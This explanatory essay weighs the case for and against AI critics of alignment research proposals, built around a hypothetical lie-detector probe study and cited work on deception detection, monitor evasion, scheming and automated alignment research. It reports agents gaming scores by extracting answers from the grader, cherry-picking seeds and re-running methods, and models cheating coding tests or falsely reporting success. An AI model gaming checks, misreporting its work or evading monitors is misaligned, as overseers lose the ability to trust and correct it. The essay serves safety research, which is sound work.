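# AI Critics for Alignment Research Proposals: How to Build Them and How to Test Them

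## What an AI critic does, and why alignment proposals are hard to criticise

An AI critic is a language model that reads a research plan and writes down what is wrong with it. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The plans discussed here come from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, including future systems that may be more capable than the people who check them. Alignment researchers study, for example, why models flatter their users and how to detect when a model lies.

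A research proposal gives a question, a method, and an account of what the result would show. A critique states one or more flaws in the proposal and why they matter. Because nobody has done the work yet, the critic has no results to check and must judge whether the result would answer the question if everything went to plan. People have long done this for one another in grant panels and lab meetings. Language models can now do it too, but people disagree about how far to rely on them.

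### A lie detector and three objections

Suppose a team wants to build a lie detector for language models. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a simple classifier called a probe can learn to tell from them whether the text is a lie. The team will ask a model 1,000 factual questions, instructing it to answer half of them truthfully and lie on the rest. The team will then train the probe on 800 of the answers and test it on the other 200. If the probe classifies at least 95 per cent of those 200 correctly, the team will conclude that developers can use it to catch a model that is deceiving them.

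Even a perfect score would not support the team's conclusion, because the team instructed the model to tell every lie in the test. The probe may learn to recognise the instruction rather than the lie, and a model that deceives its developers of its own accord has received no such instruction.

A minor objection is that the team plans to train the probe only once, so nobody will know how much of the score is luck. Training it five times from different random starting points would take an afternoon and probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

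A critic might wrongly object that the model will learn to hide its lies from the probe. This sounds expert because it is true of some other proposals. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that models can learn to evade a monitor when their training rewards them for a low reading on it. But this proposal never trains the model on the probe's output, so the objection does not apply.

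The team is invented, but the fatal objection has applied to real detectors. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained lie detectors on two models and separated the lies each model told under instruction from those it told unprompted. They paired each lie with a truthful answer to the same scenario. The detector gave the lie the more suspicious score in 90 to 100 per cent of pairs when the lie was instructed, but in only 53 to 72 per cent when it was unprompted, where guessing would give 50. At the threshold they would use in practice, the detector flagged 9 per cent of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2 per cent of the larger one's. They caution that the unprompted lies were subtle, working by omission or euphemism, and that several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the honest answer did. Some of the gap may therefore come from the kind of lie rather than the missing instruction.

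*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of what probes detect. In one test, the model must add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting instruction, and the false one as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that has learned to track obedience to instructions labels the true answer false and the false answer true. All eight probes, taken from earlier work, failed at least one of three such tests. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) likewise warns that a probe can be near perfect on data like its training data and worse than chance elsewhere.

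Adding real lies to the test, the obvious fix, is a research problem in itself. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), argues that researchers do not yet have the examples they would need, ones they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. A model told to play a deceiver may be deceiving, or it may just be following instructions inside a fiction, and the paper argues that it is unclear which.

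### Finding, weighing and deciding

Reviewers tend to conflate finding a flaw with judging how much it matters. For example, a reviewer might notice that a team testing a lie-detection probe instructed the model to tell every lie in the test. How much this matters depends on what the team wants to conclude. It is fatal if the team wants to draw a conclusion about models that lie without being told to, but it would be only a limitation of the study if the team claimed just that its probe recognises lies told on instruction.

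Somebody then has to decide whether the work should go ahead. That depends on the proposal, what the experiment costs, and what else the team could do with the month. A funder might sensibly pay for the lie-detector study as a cheap pilot if the team narrows its claim, and might turn down a flawless proposal because the result would not change what anyone does.

A critic that is good at one of these jobs may be bad at another. It might list every weakness in the plan without knowing which one is fatal. It might also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as rejecting the lie-detector proposal because of the false objection. A test that graded only verdicts would count that answer as fully correct.

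### Recall and precision

Two measures describe how well a critic finds flaws.

Recall = real flaws the critic found ÷ all real flaws in the proposal

Precision = real flaws the critic found ÷ all objections the critic raised

Suppose the lie-detector proposal has four real flaws, one fatal and three minor. Critic A raises six objections, of which three are the minor flaws and three are false, so its recall is 3/4 (75 per cent) and its precision is 3/6 (50 per cent). Critic B raises two objections, the fatal flaw and a false one, so its precision is also 50 per cent but its recall is only 25 per cent. A scores higher because recall and precision treat all flaws equally, even though only B would have saved the team from a worthless experiment.

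The same measures apply to whole proposals. Suppose 5 proposals in a batch of 20 have a fatal flaw. A critic that flags 8 proposals as fatally flawed, 4 of them correctly, has a recall of 80 per cent and a precision of 50 per cent. A critic that flags all 20 has perfect recall, but its precision is 25 per cent, the share of bad proposals in the batch. Either figure is easy to raise on its own. A critic can raise recall by objecting to everything, or precision by objecting only when it is certain.

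Both measures also require someone to know which flaws are real. For the lie detector, testers would need an authoritative answer on whether lies told on instruction can stand in for spontaneous ones. Testers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw in a sound proposal, but then they learn only about the kinds of flaws people know how to plant.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Alignment researchers describe this difficulty with the terms "crisp" and "fuzzy", which they take from a November 2024 essay by Jan Leike on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines a crisp task as one with clear criteria of success, where experts reliably agree on the right answer. Examples are proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no such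 criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy. People recognise a picture of a bus without trouble, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute worry about the narrower class of hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgement makes systematic errors. More checking by the same sort of person does not help much with these tasks, because the checkers make the same errors.

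The lie-detector proposal contains both kinds. Whether the probe sorts 95 per cent of the test answers correctly is crisp, but the proposal's value depends on a fuzzy question, which is whether that result applies to a model with its own reasons to deceive. Capabilities research, which aims to make models more able, has less of this problem because researchers can usually measure the ability they want to improve. Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model will do harm, but they mostly have to measure a substitute, such as a test score, a reading from a probe or the behaviour of a weaker model.

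In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research a little differently. He separates "number-go-up" work, which is judged by whether some metric improved, from normal science, and both from conceptual research, which is checked mainly by people thinking about it. Much alignment research seems to him like normal science, which he notes humanity has a pretty good record of evaluating. That is a fair reason not to treat the whole field as impossible to judge. The lie detector doesn't fit neatly into one of his categories, though, because it is an ordinary experiment whose meaning depends on a conceptual question about what counts as a lie.

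### Why later experience may not correct the error

Later work has corrected many bad judgements in science. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. This sort of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology.

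The decisive test of an alignment proposal may be too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient provides direct feedback, but the patient may die if the drug fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about its effects on patients. A company that wants a more profitable AI can let it trade with real money and accept some losses. But developers can't release a dangerously misaligned system and adjust its training after a catastrophe.

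For example, a lie detector might miss a model's spontaneous lies and report that the model is honest, just as it would for a model that really was honest. Developers who trust that result have no particular reason to look further, and they might discover the fault only after the model has taken advantage of their trust.

Leike is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he argues that people do not have to align a superintelligence directly. They need a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they have good grounds to trust. They can still read and understand what such a model does, and the improvements leading up to it look gradual, so developers can adapt their safeguards as they go. By this argument, a fault in the lie detector might well come to light on today's models, where people can compare what the model said with a log of what it did. That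 seems right as long as people have an independent way to tell when a model has lied. The two sides disagree about how long that will be, and about how much of what researchers learn from present models will hold for much stronger ones. Leike himself says that his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025.

### More ideas than people can read

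Criticism of proposals has become more urgent because AI systems now produce them too. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) that did alignment research with very little guidance. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

Their problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. It is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR).

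PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct answers − weak teacher's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

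The agents also gamed the scoring in unforeseen ways. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. On coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They tried many random seeds and kept the lucky ones. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Because they could submit as often as they liked, the 0.97 comes from a test set they had in effect been practising on. One of two leading ideas carried over to both mathematics and coding, and the other failed on coding. When one of the top methods was tried with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

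A larger study followed, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults of language models, including flattery, deception and complying with requests designed to get around safety training. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and tested them on a small model, trying to raise its scores on three to five standard tests, or benchmarks. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

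For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing a score and the people could not, and because their figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

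The agents produced 1,601 methods. At an hour each, one person working full time would need 40 weeks to read them. Chen and colleagues had models do much of the checking. Each agent had to write up its method before seeing any result. One model compared the write-up with the code, and a second looked afterwards for cheating. The second model found 39 cases, 26 of which involved re-running an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

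In both studies the agents could see from a score whether an idea had worked. Criticism in advance matters less in such cases, because trying an idea takes little effort. Wen and colleagues found that choosing specific ideas beforehand made their agents do much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. They describe their problem as "outcome-gradable", and Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The lie-detector proposal is research of that kind, and its fatal flaw would remain even after the team ran it and got a score.

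Having a benchmark doesn't always settle the fuzzy question either. Chen and colleagues cite MASK, a set of scenarios that press a model to say something false, as an example of a public benchmark for deception, but Smith and colleagues take one of their examples of the role-play problem from it. An agent could spend days improving a model's score on such a test before anyone had established that the model was deceiving.

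## The case for relying on AI critics

The main argument for AI critics is that people can judge research more easily than they can produce it. If that holds for alignment, researchers could let models write most proposals and spend their own time checking them with help from critics. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made this argument most fully in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022).

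### Why checking might be easier than doing

Leike's first example comes from computer science. For many puzzles, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one, and most computer scientists believe none exists. He sees the same pattern in everyday life. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build one. Dietary supplements are an exception because buyers would need a laboratory to find out what is in the pills. He notes that bad products often flood such markets.

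His closest comparison to alignment research is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that authors spend more than 1,000 hours on a paper and its four reviewers spend about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77 per cent of the time.

Much of that agreement could arise by chance. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions, and two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The real committees' agreement was about 40 per cent of the way from chance to perfect. Where they agreed, both might have been wrong. They also had finished papers with results, which the reviewer of a proposal does not.

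Leike acknowledges that checking work is sometimes harder than doing it. For example, it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. An adversary can make checking even harder. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this will judge the training code harmless. If reviewers are afraid to run a piece of code, rewriting it themselves may be easier than finding any harmful code hidden in it.

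Leike is also less hopeful about philosophy. In an Alignment Forum comment, collected in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that an AI could more easily write a persuasive and hard-to-refute manifesto than a persuasive false claim about mathematics or data. Alignment proposals, such as the lie-detector proposal, often contain both philosophical claims and claims about mathematics or data.

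His last argument is that the alternative would be bad for everyone. If people could not evaluate alignment proposals, a person who found a good one could not convince anyone else to use it, and every AI developer would have to solve the problem alone. This is a reason to hope that the claim is true, but it isn't evidence for it. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that people are more likely to be convinced too easily.

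### Two versions of the claim

In a 2022 thread on the same forum, Leike separated a strong version of the claim from a weak one. The strong version is that people can tell all the good alignment proposals from the bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If that were true, it would be enough for developers to train a model on people's ratings of its proposals. Leike thought this version was probably false, though he was unsure about the first systems able to do useful alignment work. He agreed that people will eventually find it very hard to tell a good AI-written proposal from one that only looks good.

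The weak version is that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. Critics may help with evaluation by pointing out flaws that people would miss alone. But showing that a critic improves its reader's judgement doesn't establish even the weak version, because the same model might help someone writing a misleading proposal even more.

Leike added that when people decide which proposals to accept, precision (the share of accepted proposals that are good) matters much more than recall (the share of good proposals that people accept). Computing power can make up for poor recall. If reviewers reject four out of five good proposals, a model can write five times as many. Accepting a bad proposal is harder to correct, because a developer may use it to build the next generation of AI.

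It is worse for a critic to miss a fatal flaw than to raise a false objection. A false objection may lead the team to reject a good proposal, which it can replace, but a missed flaw may lead it to accept a bad one.

Using more computing power to write more proposals doesn't improve precision, however. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are good, and reviewers accept half of the good ones and 1 per cent of the bad ones. They accept 5 good proposals and about 10 bad ones. If the model writes 10,000, they accept about 50 good and 99 bad, so the share that is good is still about a third. To raise that share, they have to review better or start with better proposals.

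### An early experiment with summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, provided the first substantial evidence that AI critics help people. The critics were language models trained on critiques written by people. The work was an early step towards CriticGPT, OpenAI's later critic of code.

The models criticised short summaries that answered a question about a passage. One question was about the setting of a story with a quiet king. The summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that this kingdom was in a video game, *Minecraft*.

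In the main experiment, paid contractors listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model. A third of the summaries came from the model itself and a third from people trying to write good ones. People wrote the remaining third to mislead, planting a flaw that would be hard to spot.

The contractors who saw critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than those who worked alone. On the model's own summaries, contractors found a flaw 54 per cent of the time without critiques and 78 per cent of the time with them. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but contractors who saw critiques also found more of the serious ones.

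The planted flaws help to show that the critiques led people to real flaws, not just false objections, because the writer of each misleading summary knew what was wrong with it. Contractors found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time alone and 45 per cent of the time with critiques. The writers also judged whether each objection was valid, and 73 per cent passed without critiques, compared with 71 per cent with them. The critiques therefore raised recall with almost no loss of precision, although people using them still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

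Saunders and colleagues had first tried a different task, in which people chose the better of two summaries. They treated the combined view of five unaided people as the right answer. Critiques written by people made readers significantly more accurate, but the model's critiques produced only a small improvement, which could have been noise. Their evidence that critics help people find flaws is therefore stronger than their evidence for help with choosing the better summary.

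Saunders and colleagues also compared five models of different ability. Stronger models write better summaries, so their critics have less to find. The share of summaries in which the contractors found no fault rose from under 15 per cent for the weakest models to over 30 per cent for the best. Even so, the stronger models wrote helpful critiques of their own work more often. This is encouraging if critics are to keep up with the models they criticise. But the pattern was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition and logic puzzles, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental.

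The summaries were also easy to judge, since each took a person about ten minutes and required no specialist knowledge. Leike found this encouraging because a model no better than people had still helped them with a job they could already do. Saunders and colleagues warned that the result might not carry over to harder tasks.

### Flaws a model detects but does not state

A model might be able to tell that a proposal is bad without being able to say why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues separated three abilities: generating (writing an answer), discriminating (saying whether an answer has a flaw), and critiquing (stating the flaw so that a person can recognise it).

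They put generating, discriminating and critiquing on one scale by having the model write two answers to the same question. The generating score, G, is the quality of an answer taken at random. The discriminating score, D, is the quality of the answer that ranks higher on the model's own yes-or-no judgement. For the critiquing score, C, the model writes a critique of each answer and a person rates how serious each critique is. C is the quality of the answer with the less serious critique. The differences between pairs of these scores give three gaps.

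Generator–discriminator gap = D − G

Generator–critique gap = C − G

Critique–discriminator gap = D − C

One way to measure quality is to count how often the chosen answer beats the first one the model wrote, with a tie counting as half a win. G is then 50 per cent by definition. Perfect choices between two answers would score 75 per cent, because half the time the first answer is the better one and ties with itself. Suppose D is 62 per cent and C is 57. D is 12 points above G, so the model can often tell which of its answers is worse. C is 7 points above G, so the model's critiques help a person tell too. The 5 points between D and C are lost between detecting a flaw and explaining it.

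If C were lower than G, the model could write good answers but could not explain what was wrong with worse ones. People using its critiques to train it would then reward answers that merely looked good.

On summaries, the models were better at discriminating than at critiquing, and this critique–discriminator gap did not shrink as they improved. Results on artificial tasks were mixed, and on addition critiquing scored higher than discriminating. Critiquing could score higher because a person threw out bad critiques, while discriminating had no such help.

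A model that detects a flaw without stating it would be a bad critic of the lie-detector proposal. It might give the proposal a low score but write only that the team should train the probe more than once. Someone who saw only the critique would think the plan needed only one more afternoon of work.

The gap alone doesn't show why the model left the flaw out. The model might be omitting a flaw it has detected, or it might have nothing it could put into words. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator could recognise a contractor's writing style and mark the summary down because that contractor tends to make mistakes. The low score would then be a good guess, but the model would have no specific flaw to report. In either case, seeing the score alongside the critique gives a reader some protection, because a low score with only trivial objections is a reason to look again.

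Leike thought the gap was surprisingly small, and he reported that OpenAI had since struggled to produce a clear example of it, even with code written for that purpose. It worried him that the gap did not shrink in larger models. But he argued that a critic need not report every flaw it detects, provided people have some other way to find the rest. If a model relies on a hunch it cannot support, the critic can point out that the evidence is missing, and people can reject the work. They will lose some good work this way, but he considered that acceptable in alignment research because it does not have to compete in a market.

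### What false alarms cost

Some people would accept a critic that is nearly always wrong. Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* sought examples of research tasks that AI might help with, and one suggestion was a model that searches past writing on alignment for hidden errors. Its proposer thought that most of the output might be garbage, but that one real discovery would be worth thousands of false positives because a mistaken assumption could be misdirecting the whole field.

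A simple calculation shows when this works. Reading objections pays for itself if the critic's precision is above a break-even point.

Break-even precision = cost of checking one objection ÷ value of catching one real flaw

Suppose catching a fatal flaw saves one researcher a month of wasted work, or 160 hours. At $150 an hour, the figure Chen and colleagues used, that saves $24,000. If an objection takes ten minutes to check, each check costs $25, and the team breaks even when one objection in 960 is right. If checking takes two working days, it costs $2,400, and one objection in ten must be right to break even.

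Thousands of false alarms can therefore be worth reading if each takes minutes to dismiss. Checking 5,000 objections at ten minutes each would cost $125,000. One real discovery would repay that if it saved six researchers a month each. In the summary experiments, reading critiques added almost no time. In an early trial by Saunders and colleagues, people spent about 6.3 minutes on a summary whether they saw eight critiques or none. Objections to a research proposal will usually take longer to check, since dismissing a false one may mean working through the whole method.

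The calculation also assumes that readers never believe a false alarm. Suppose a critic raises 1,000 objections, each to a different proposal, and 10 are right. Acting on those 10 saves $240,000, and checking all 1,000 at ten minutes each costs $25,000. If the reader believes 1 per cent of the 990 false objections, the team drops about 10 sound studies. If losing a sound study costs as much as running a worthless one, those losses cancel almost all of the $240,000, and the team has still spent $25,000 on checking.

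A supporter of critics could reply that one of these two mistakes is worse than the other. If a critic wrongly rejects a good proposal, a model can easily write another, while developers who trust a broken lie detector may lose far more than a month's work. This is Leike's point about precision, and it seems right where good proposals are easy to replace. It is less persuasive for a rare good idea, especially an unfamiliar one that the same critic would reject every time.

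### What would count against this view

Leike said that if reviewers of research agreed no more often than chance, this would count against his view, and he would expect alignment research to be harder to automate. The natural test is to give the same alignment proposals to separate groups of experts and see whether they agree. A failure to agree would be a bad sign, though agreement would not prove the experts right.

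If this view is right, the results on summaries should also extend to harder material. People who read an AI's critiques should find more of the fatal flaws in alignment proposals than people working alone, without believing many more false objections. They should also need far less time than doing the research themselves would take. As models improve, the gap between the flaws they can detect and the flaws they can explain should not grow.

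In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike counts automated alignment research as a hard fuzzy task, but argues that researchers have made several parts of it measurable. His plan could still work if models turn out to be poor judges of which ideas are promising. In that case, he suggests letting them try many ideas, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments. That would not help with a proposal like the lie detector, whose flaw would remain even if the experiment succeeded.

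A contest could test the weak version. One team would use a model to write alignment proposals, some sound and some with a hidden fatal flaw, and a second team of equal skill would use the same model to identify the flawed ones. If the weak version is true, the second team should catch most of the flawed proposals without rejecting most of the sound ones, and should keep doing so when both teams get a stronger model.

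## The case against relying on AI critics

A contest in which one team hides flaws and another looks for them would test critics against people who are trying to fool them. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents doing alignment research could convince their developers that a dangerous model is safe even if none of the agents was trying to sabotage the work. They write about automated research in general, but the argument also applies to critics, because a critique of an alignment proposal is itself research that people may find hard to check.

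### A mistake nobody planted

In one plan, developers use one generation of AI agents to help align the next. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new agents are to be scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the risk looks low enough, the developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess the generation after them, and people do less of the work each time.

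Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research that looks convincing but contains a serious mistake that nobody notices. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The agents could already be scheming and sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next generation, though the developers would then at least know that they had failed. Since the argument doesn't depend on scheming, proof that the agents were not scheming would not answer it.

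The mistake can arise in tasks that are hard to supervise. One is judging how well a substitute measure, such as a score on an honesty test, predicts what a model will do once released. Another is combining many such results into one estimate. In a footnote, the paper adds deciding which lines of research are worth pursuing, which is close to what a critic of proposals does.

Agents learn these jobs from human ratings and examples. If the people rating lie-detector studies think that lies told on instruction are a good substitute for spontaneous ones, they will give a good rating to an agent that designs a study using instructed lies. Later reviewers who think the same way will approve the design.

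Tasks that look well defined can still require judgements of this kind. For example, an agent searching a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build situations that might provoke them, and interpret what the model does.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models already make many errors in complex work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. But people caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Nobody can give an example of an error that nobody has noticed, so the case against relying on AI critics depends on the reasons for expecting unnoticed errors.

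### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human research contains errors too. The paper gives five reasons why those in AI research may be harder to find.

One problem is optimisation pressure. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes only the mistakes people notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes before training and reviewers would notice 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the work is far better, but reviewers can't see the ten mistakes that remain, so their approval is very weak evidence that the work has none.

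Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they might recognise a test from clues that a human reviewer would never think to check. An AI critic might be better than a person at spotting such clues, or it might miss them for the same reason the agent did.

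Agents that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training methods are likely to make the same mistakes. If the critic is a copy of the model that wrote the proposal, it may share the assumption that caused the error in it.

The volume of research makes this harder. A larger body of work has more hidden connections between its parts, and reviewers with too much to read are more likely to miss things. The 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents produced are an early example of this volume. When people rely on a critic to choose what they read, they may never see the proposals it wrongly passed.

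Finally, aligning a very capable system may require arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or patterns learned from vast amounts of data. A critic might find a real flaw in such an argument but be unable to explain it in terms its readers understand. The readers would then have to decide whether to trust the objection without being able to check it.

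Incomprehensible arguments and inhuman mistakes are mostly concerns about future systems. Optimisation pressure is the most serious concern for today's AI critics because it affects any model trained on people's approval.

Errors could also spread if agents begin to choose the measures of success, which people have mostly chosen so far. For example, people devised "performance gap recovered", the measure that Wen and colleagues' agents tried to raise. If an agent devised a flawed measure, every study that tried to raise scores on it would inherit the flaw.

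### Ten sound papers with the same weakness

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it reports its results correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but if they all depend on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, they may all mislead in the same way.

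Suppose the developers initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that the model is scheming. A model that isn't scheming would pass all ten studies, while a schemer would have a 50 per cent chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, a schemer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all. If the model passes them all, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent.

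Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the studies share a mistaken assumption that would let any schemer pass.

Chance that a schemer passes all ten = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.101

Chance that the model is scheming = 0.101 ÷ (0.101 + 1) ≈ 9 per cent

The risk is more than 90 times what the developers would calculate if they treated the studies as independent. Ten more studies with the same assumption would still leave it at about 9 per cent.

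The ten proposals might share the assumption that lies told on instruction resemble spontaneous ones. A critic reading each proposal separately could mention this every time as a limitation, and nobody would realise that the whole case depended on it unless someone looked at the proposals together.

An agent could make the papers easier to combine by selecting a few key ones, but people would have to trust its selection. The connections between papers can also change. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, for example, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

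### What approval teaches a critic

Developers can train a critic by asking people to rate its objections and rewarding it for the ones they consider valid. The critic then learns which flaws people accept as flaws. These include flaws that people miss on their own but recognise once a critique points them out, as contractors did in the study by Saunders and colleagues.

This sort of training fails when raters dismiss a flaw even after reading a clear explanation of it. If the raters believe that instructed lies are good enough, they will mark down the fatal objection to the lie-detector proposal and reward the minor one about training the probe only once. With enough training, the critic will stop raising the fatal objection. It may also learn to make the false objection about models hiding their lies, if that sounds expert to the raters.

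Expert raters help only if they are right, and alignment experts often disagree. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* gives the example of training models on human feedback, which some researchers consider valuable for alignment and others do not. A critic trained on one camp's ratings would learn that camp's objections to the other's work.

Developers could instead train a model on a related task that has known answers. Bowkis and colleagues consider training it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, so that it might learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the training may not help.

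The paper also discusses splitting a hard question into easier ones that people can check. One of these might be how much an experiment on a small model reveals about the next generation of agents, which still requires judgement and which experts may disagree about. The method is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the original question, but the paper argues that existing versions have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are correlated.

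### The older argument about persuasion

Similar objections appeared earlier in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, the 2022 forum thread in which Leike separated the strong and weak versions of his claim. Wei Dai thought that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and he pointed to the history of philosophy and cryptography. He thought that stating an argument mathematically would not help much, because people would still need an informal argument that the mathematics described what they cared about.

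His main example was AES, a widely used encryption method. He guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise a good method, including discovering the attacks it would have to resist. Even so, nobody has proved AES secure. If people did learn to keep looking for flaws in alignment proposals, the counterarguments might have flaws of their own, and someone would have to decide when it was safe to stop looking and run the system.

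Another commenter replied that recognising an attack on an encryption method is clearly easier than inventing one. That is encouraging for AI critics, because the critic has to come up with the objection and the reader only has to recognise that it is right. But Wei Dai thought that cryptography was easier than alignment and that philosophy was a better comparison. People can often test an attack on a cipher by trying it, but there may be no similar way to test an objection to an alignment proposal.

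Elsewhere in the thread, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that rewarding proposals for looking good to reviewers also rewards proposals that fool them. Of all possible ten-page documents that look like good alignment proposals, he argued, only a small fraction would be good. Another commenter illustrated this with hypothetical figures of 2²⁰⁰ promising proposals and 2¹⁰⁰ correct ones. A promising proposal picked at random would then have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct, and choosing the ones that looked most promising would not improve the odds.

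Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the same calculation would apply to proposals written by people. He thought it more informative to imagine delegating the research to a human sociopath, who would find it easier to fool the reviewers than to do good work if the evaluation were short. In a long evaluation, with well-informed critics pointing out flaws, good work would soon become the easier option, though this would depend on the kind of work.

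Wentworth replied that people can examine their own reasoning and let others follow it, whereas an AI might find it easier to fake reasoning that people could follow than to actually reason that way. The two agreed that their main disagreement was whether better human evaluation would make much difference. Christiano seems right that counting the possible bad proposals doesn't help much in predicting which ones an author will write. But his argument depends on critics who understand the subject as well as the author does, and the dispute is over whether AI critics can understand alignment research that well.

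### Carlsmith's middle position

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues about some kinds of alignment research and shares many of their worries about others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he sorts research by how people can check it, not by how original it is. He worries most about conceptual research, in which he includes philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, because disagreements there tend to persist. He does not count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a conceptual breakthrough, because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

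He also distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a textbook on string theory is accurate can read it or find out who wrote it and how. People usually have both kinds of evidence about a colleague's research, including good reason to believe that the colleague is trying to get things right. They have less evidence about the process behind an AI's work, so they have to judge the work itself more carefully.

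An AI critic helps people judge research proposals, but people also need a reason to trust the critic. Testing it on proposals with planted flaws provides some evidence. However, the critic might pass by learning what people consider a good objection, and then fail on proposals where people are wrong about which objections are good.

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first. Agents could then run many experiments on ways to supervise AI and on what happens inside models, and people could use the results to evaluate conceptual work better. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he acknowledges that deciding whether such an AI is safe is partly conceptual, because it requires combining different kinds of evidence.

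He is somewhat reassured that companies will need to solve similar problems to automate other sciences. But the solutions might come too late for alignment, where mistakes may also do more harm.

The lie-detector proposal shows where Carlsmith differs from Bowkis and colleagues. He thinks people can usually settle a dispute about what an experiment means by running another one. That worked for lie detectors on current models, because Hollinsworth and colleagues could compare instructed lies with unprompted ones. Bowkis and colleagues worry about more capable models, on which the decisive experiment might be too dangerous to run.

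### Two replies

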